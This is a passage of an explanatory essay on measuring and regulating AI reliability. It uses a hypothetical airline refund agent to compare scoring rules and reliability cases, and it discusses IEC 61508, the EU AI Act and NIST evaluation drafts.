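The plain average favours X, even though X pays 20 times as many unauthorised refunds as Z. This barely affects the average because the two systems' scores for avoiding such refunds are 0.992 and 0.9996. X still ranks above Z when unauthorised refunds get 70% of the weight, and Z overtakes it only when the weight exceeds 81%. Few committees would choose such a high weight without working through an example.

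Choosing the agent whose worst score is best favours Y. This helps avoid obvious weaknesses, but it compares numbers that mean different things. Under this rule, X's weak point is its discrimination of 0.80. That value may be quite good, whereas a 0.8% rate of unauthorised refunds is eight times the limit.

If the airline first excludes every agent that breaks the limit on unauthorised refunds and then compares averages, it chooses Z. This order suits severe failures, especially irreversible ones, because good results elsewhere can't make up for them. Expected cost also gives rare, expensive failures their proper weight, but it still lets a company accept a few privacy breaches in exchange for enough convenience.

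Separate limits have two drawbacks. An agent just inside a limit passes and one just outside fails, even though a test can barely distinguish them. Each additional limit also makes it harder to pass overall. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all. It is therefore better to reserve strict limits for a few severe failures and use expected cost for the rest.

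In the pilot of its ARIA programme, which tests AI systems in realistic use, NIST combined different kinds of results in "measurement trees" (NIST, 2025). According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, evaluators can examine the results beneath a combined score. A buyer could then see why X scored well overall. A tree makes the weights easier to inspect, but somebody still has to use judgment to choose a rule for combining the results at each branch.

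The people accountable for the harm should set the weights, and those who suffer it should have a say. The airline loses money when its agent pays too much, so its managers can reasonably set the weight for that error. They shouldn't be the only ones to set the weight for a wrong refusal, because customers bear most of the harm and the airline may gain from it. Consumer law or a regulator can set a minimum weight for wrong refusals. The developer's engineers should supply the error rates and calculate the weights at which the choice would change, such as the ratio of seven in the example of the strict and lenient agents, but they have an interest in weights that favour their product. Everyone should agree on the weights before seeing how the candidates scored.

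### The written reliability case

Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. This is a document that sets out a claim and the evidence for it under fixed headings. They completed one for the self-driving cars in California. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests and propose payments of up to $200 per booking |
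| Operating conditions | Requests in English, current fare rules, named versions of the model and tools, staff approval of every payment |
| Definition of failure | A payment that the policy forbids, whether or not anyone recovers the money |
| Metrics | Unauthorised refunds per request, before and after approval |
| Test evidence | 500 trials without a failure, and 95 of 100 hidden cases caught by the reviewer |
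| Monitoring | Weekly audit of a random sample of payments, and new hidden cases every month |
| Limits and renewal | No tests with organised fraud or other languages. Retest after any change to the model, instructions, tools or fare rules |

The last row contains the seventh step of the procedure. It helps prevent the airline from later extending the system to untested uses, because a manager who wants to add a Spanish service can see that nobody has tested one. It also sets an expiry date for the evidence. A change in the documents an AI agent consults can matter as much as a change in its code.

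A system can become more important without any change to its software. The National Research Council describes a moving map in an aircraft cockpit that isn't critical to the flight until pilots come to depend on it. Similarly, airline staff might start to rely on the agent's summaries when they decide large refunds themselves, even though the case covers only small refunds. A yearly review of how people actually use the agent would detect this.

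The council also suggests that reviewing such a case should take no more than a tenth of the effort of writing it. A regulator that receives 200 cases a year, each of which took 400 hours to prepare, would then need at most 8,000 hours a year to review them, or about five full-time reviewers. Without that limit, companies could hide weak points in paperwork that nobody has time to read.

### Numbers in aviation and industrial safety

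Some industries already set limits by severity. Aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure, and IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. An annex to the standard gives the failure-free record that existing software would need for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, and these are the values at 95% confidence:

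| Level | Chance of failure each time the system has to act | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
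| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range. The refund agent's limit of 1 in 1,000 is at the strict end of level 2, so the annex gives the same 3,000 trials. The standard includes the annex as non-binding guidance.

Aviation engineers accept targets for whole systems but not failure rates for software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor argue that the usual calculations are misleading because they assume the same chance of success on every run. Software's behavior can depend on earlier runs or on the date, so running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour.

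Supporters of the calculations reply that even if a program always fails on the same input, nobody knows when that input will arrive, so failures are random from the user's point of view. This reply is stronger for language models than for ordinary software because their output is itself partly random. But the objection about changing conditions still holds. The numbers in the annex are best read as the minimum testing that could support a claim, which also needs arguments about the system's design and operating conditions.

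### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. *Article 15(3)* requires providers to declare a system's accuracy levels and metrics in the documents that accompany it.

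After a postponement, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A tumour classifier would probably fall into the second group, and an airline's refund agent into neither.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

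The standards are late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A standard on quality management came into force on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it covers how a company organises its work, not how accurate its product must be. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, still lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft, with a date of January 2027. Companies that have to choose metrics now can't wait for that part, but a written reliability case would give them most of what they need to defend their choice later.

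### NIST's drafts

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. The "TEVV" in its TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". As Pan and colleagues summarise the draft, an organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own context, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence. NIST calls the parts Events and Tools, which produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. It took comments on the draft until October 6, 2026. The method resembles the seven steps above but sets no limits.

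The January 2026 draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is narrower. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who run automated tests of language models and agents, and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on what models can do. It asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and to have evaluators report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with averages. Those additions would help a buyer with a limit on severe failures more than a more precise average would.

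Anyone writing a rule about test scores has to choose which kind of accuracy it covers. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are less certain because they depend on which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A regulator who writes "95% accuracy" into a rule should specify generalised accuracy and require its lower confidence bound to reach 95%, since users will ask questions that weren't in the test.

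### One required test or requirements fitted to the use

Regulators could instead require every product to pass the same test. Buyers could then compare products directly, and an inspector could enforce the rule without judging each company's reasoning. Vendors also couldn't choose the metric on which their product does best. The current law, as presented on the European Commission's official page *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods but names none.

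The CSET article calls it a mistake to use a single technical specification or test for reliability. Such a test may measure the wrong thing for some uses. A test that included attacks might reject a good tumour classifier, and one without them might pass a useless content filter. Developers would also tune their products to any test that stayed the same.

Hidden test data reduce the problem of models being tuned to the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data the models haven't seen, starting with those that handle both images and text. This makes the scores more trustworthy and comparable, but a hospital still has to establish that the hidden images resemble its own.

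A company that writes requirements to fit a particular use can define failure so narrowly that its product passes. For example, an airline might count a refund as unauthorised only if the customer had no booking, which would leave out overpayments to customers who had one. An auditor has to understand the business to notice this, and two auditors may disagree. NIST still leans towards flexibility. In a 2025 outline for an international testing standard, it ruled out specific prescriptions because testing methods are changing too fast.

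The choice between a common test and a standardised reliability case should depend on how narrow the use is. Tumour classifiers for the same type of slide do the same job everywhere, so a regulator could require one hidden test with slides from many hospitals and a fixed limit on missed tumours. Each hospital would then need only a smaller check with its own scanners. Refund agents work with different policies, tools and customers, so a common test would be a poor measure of how reliable any of them is. For these agents, the regulator can instead standardise the reliability case by fixing its headings and confidence level, requiring companies to set limits before they see results, and listing failures that every company must cover. It could also have an independent tester, rather than the company, write some of the trials.
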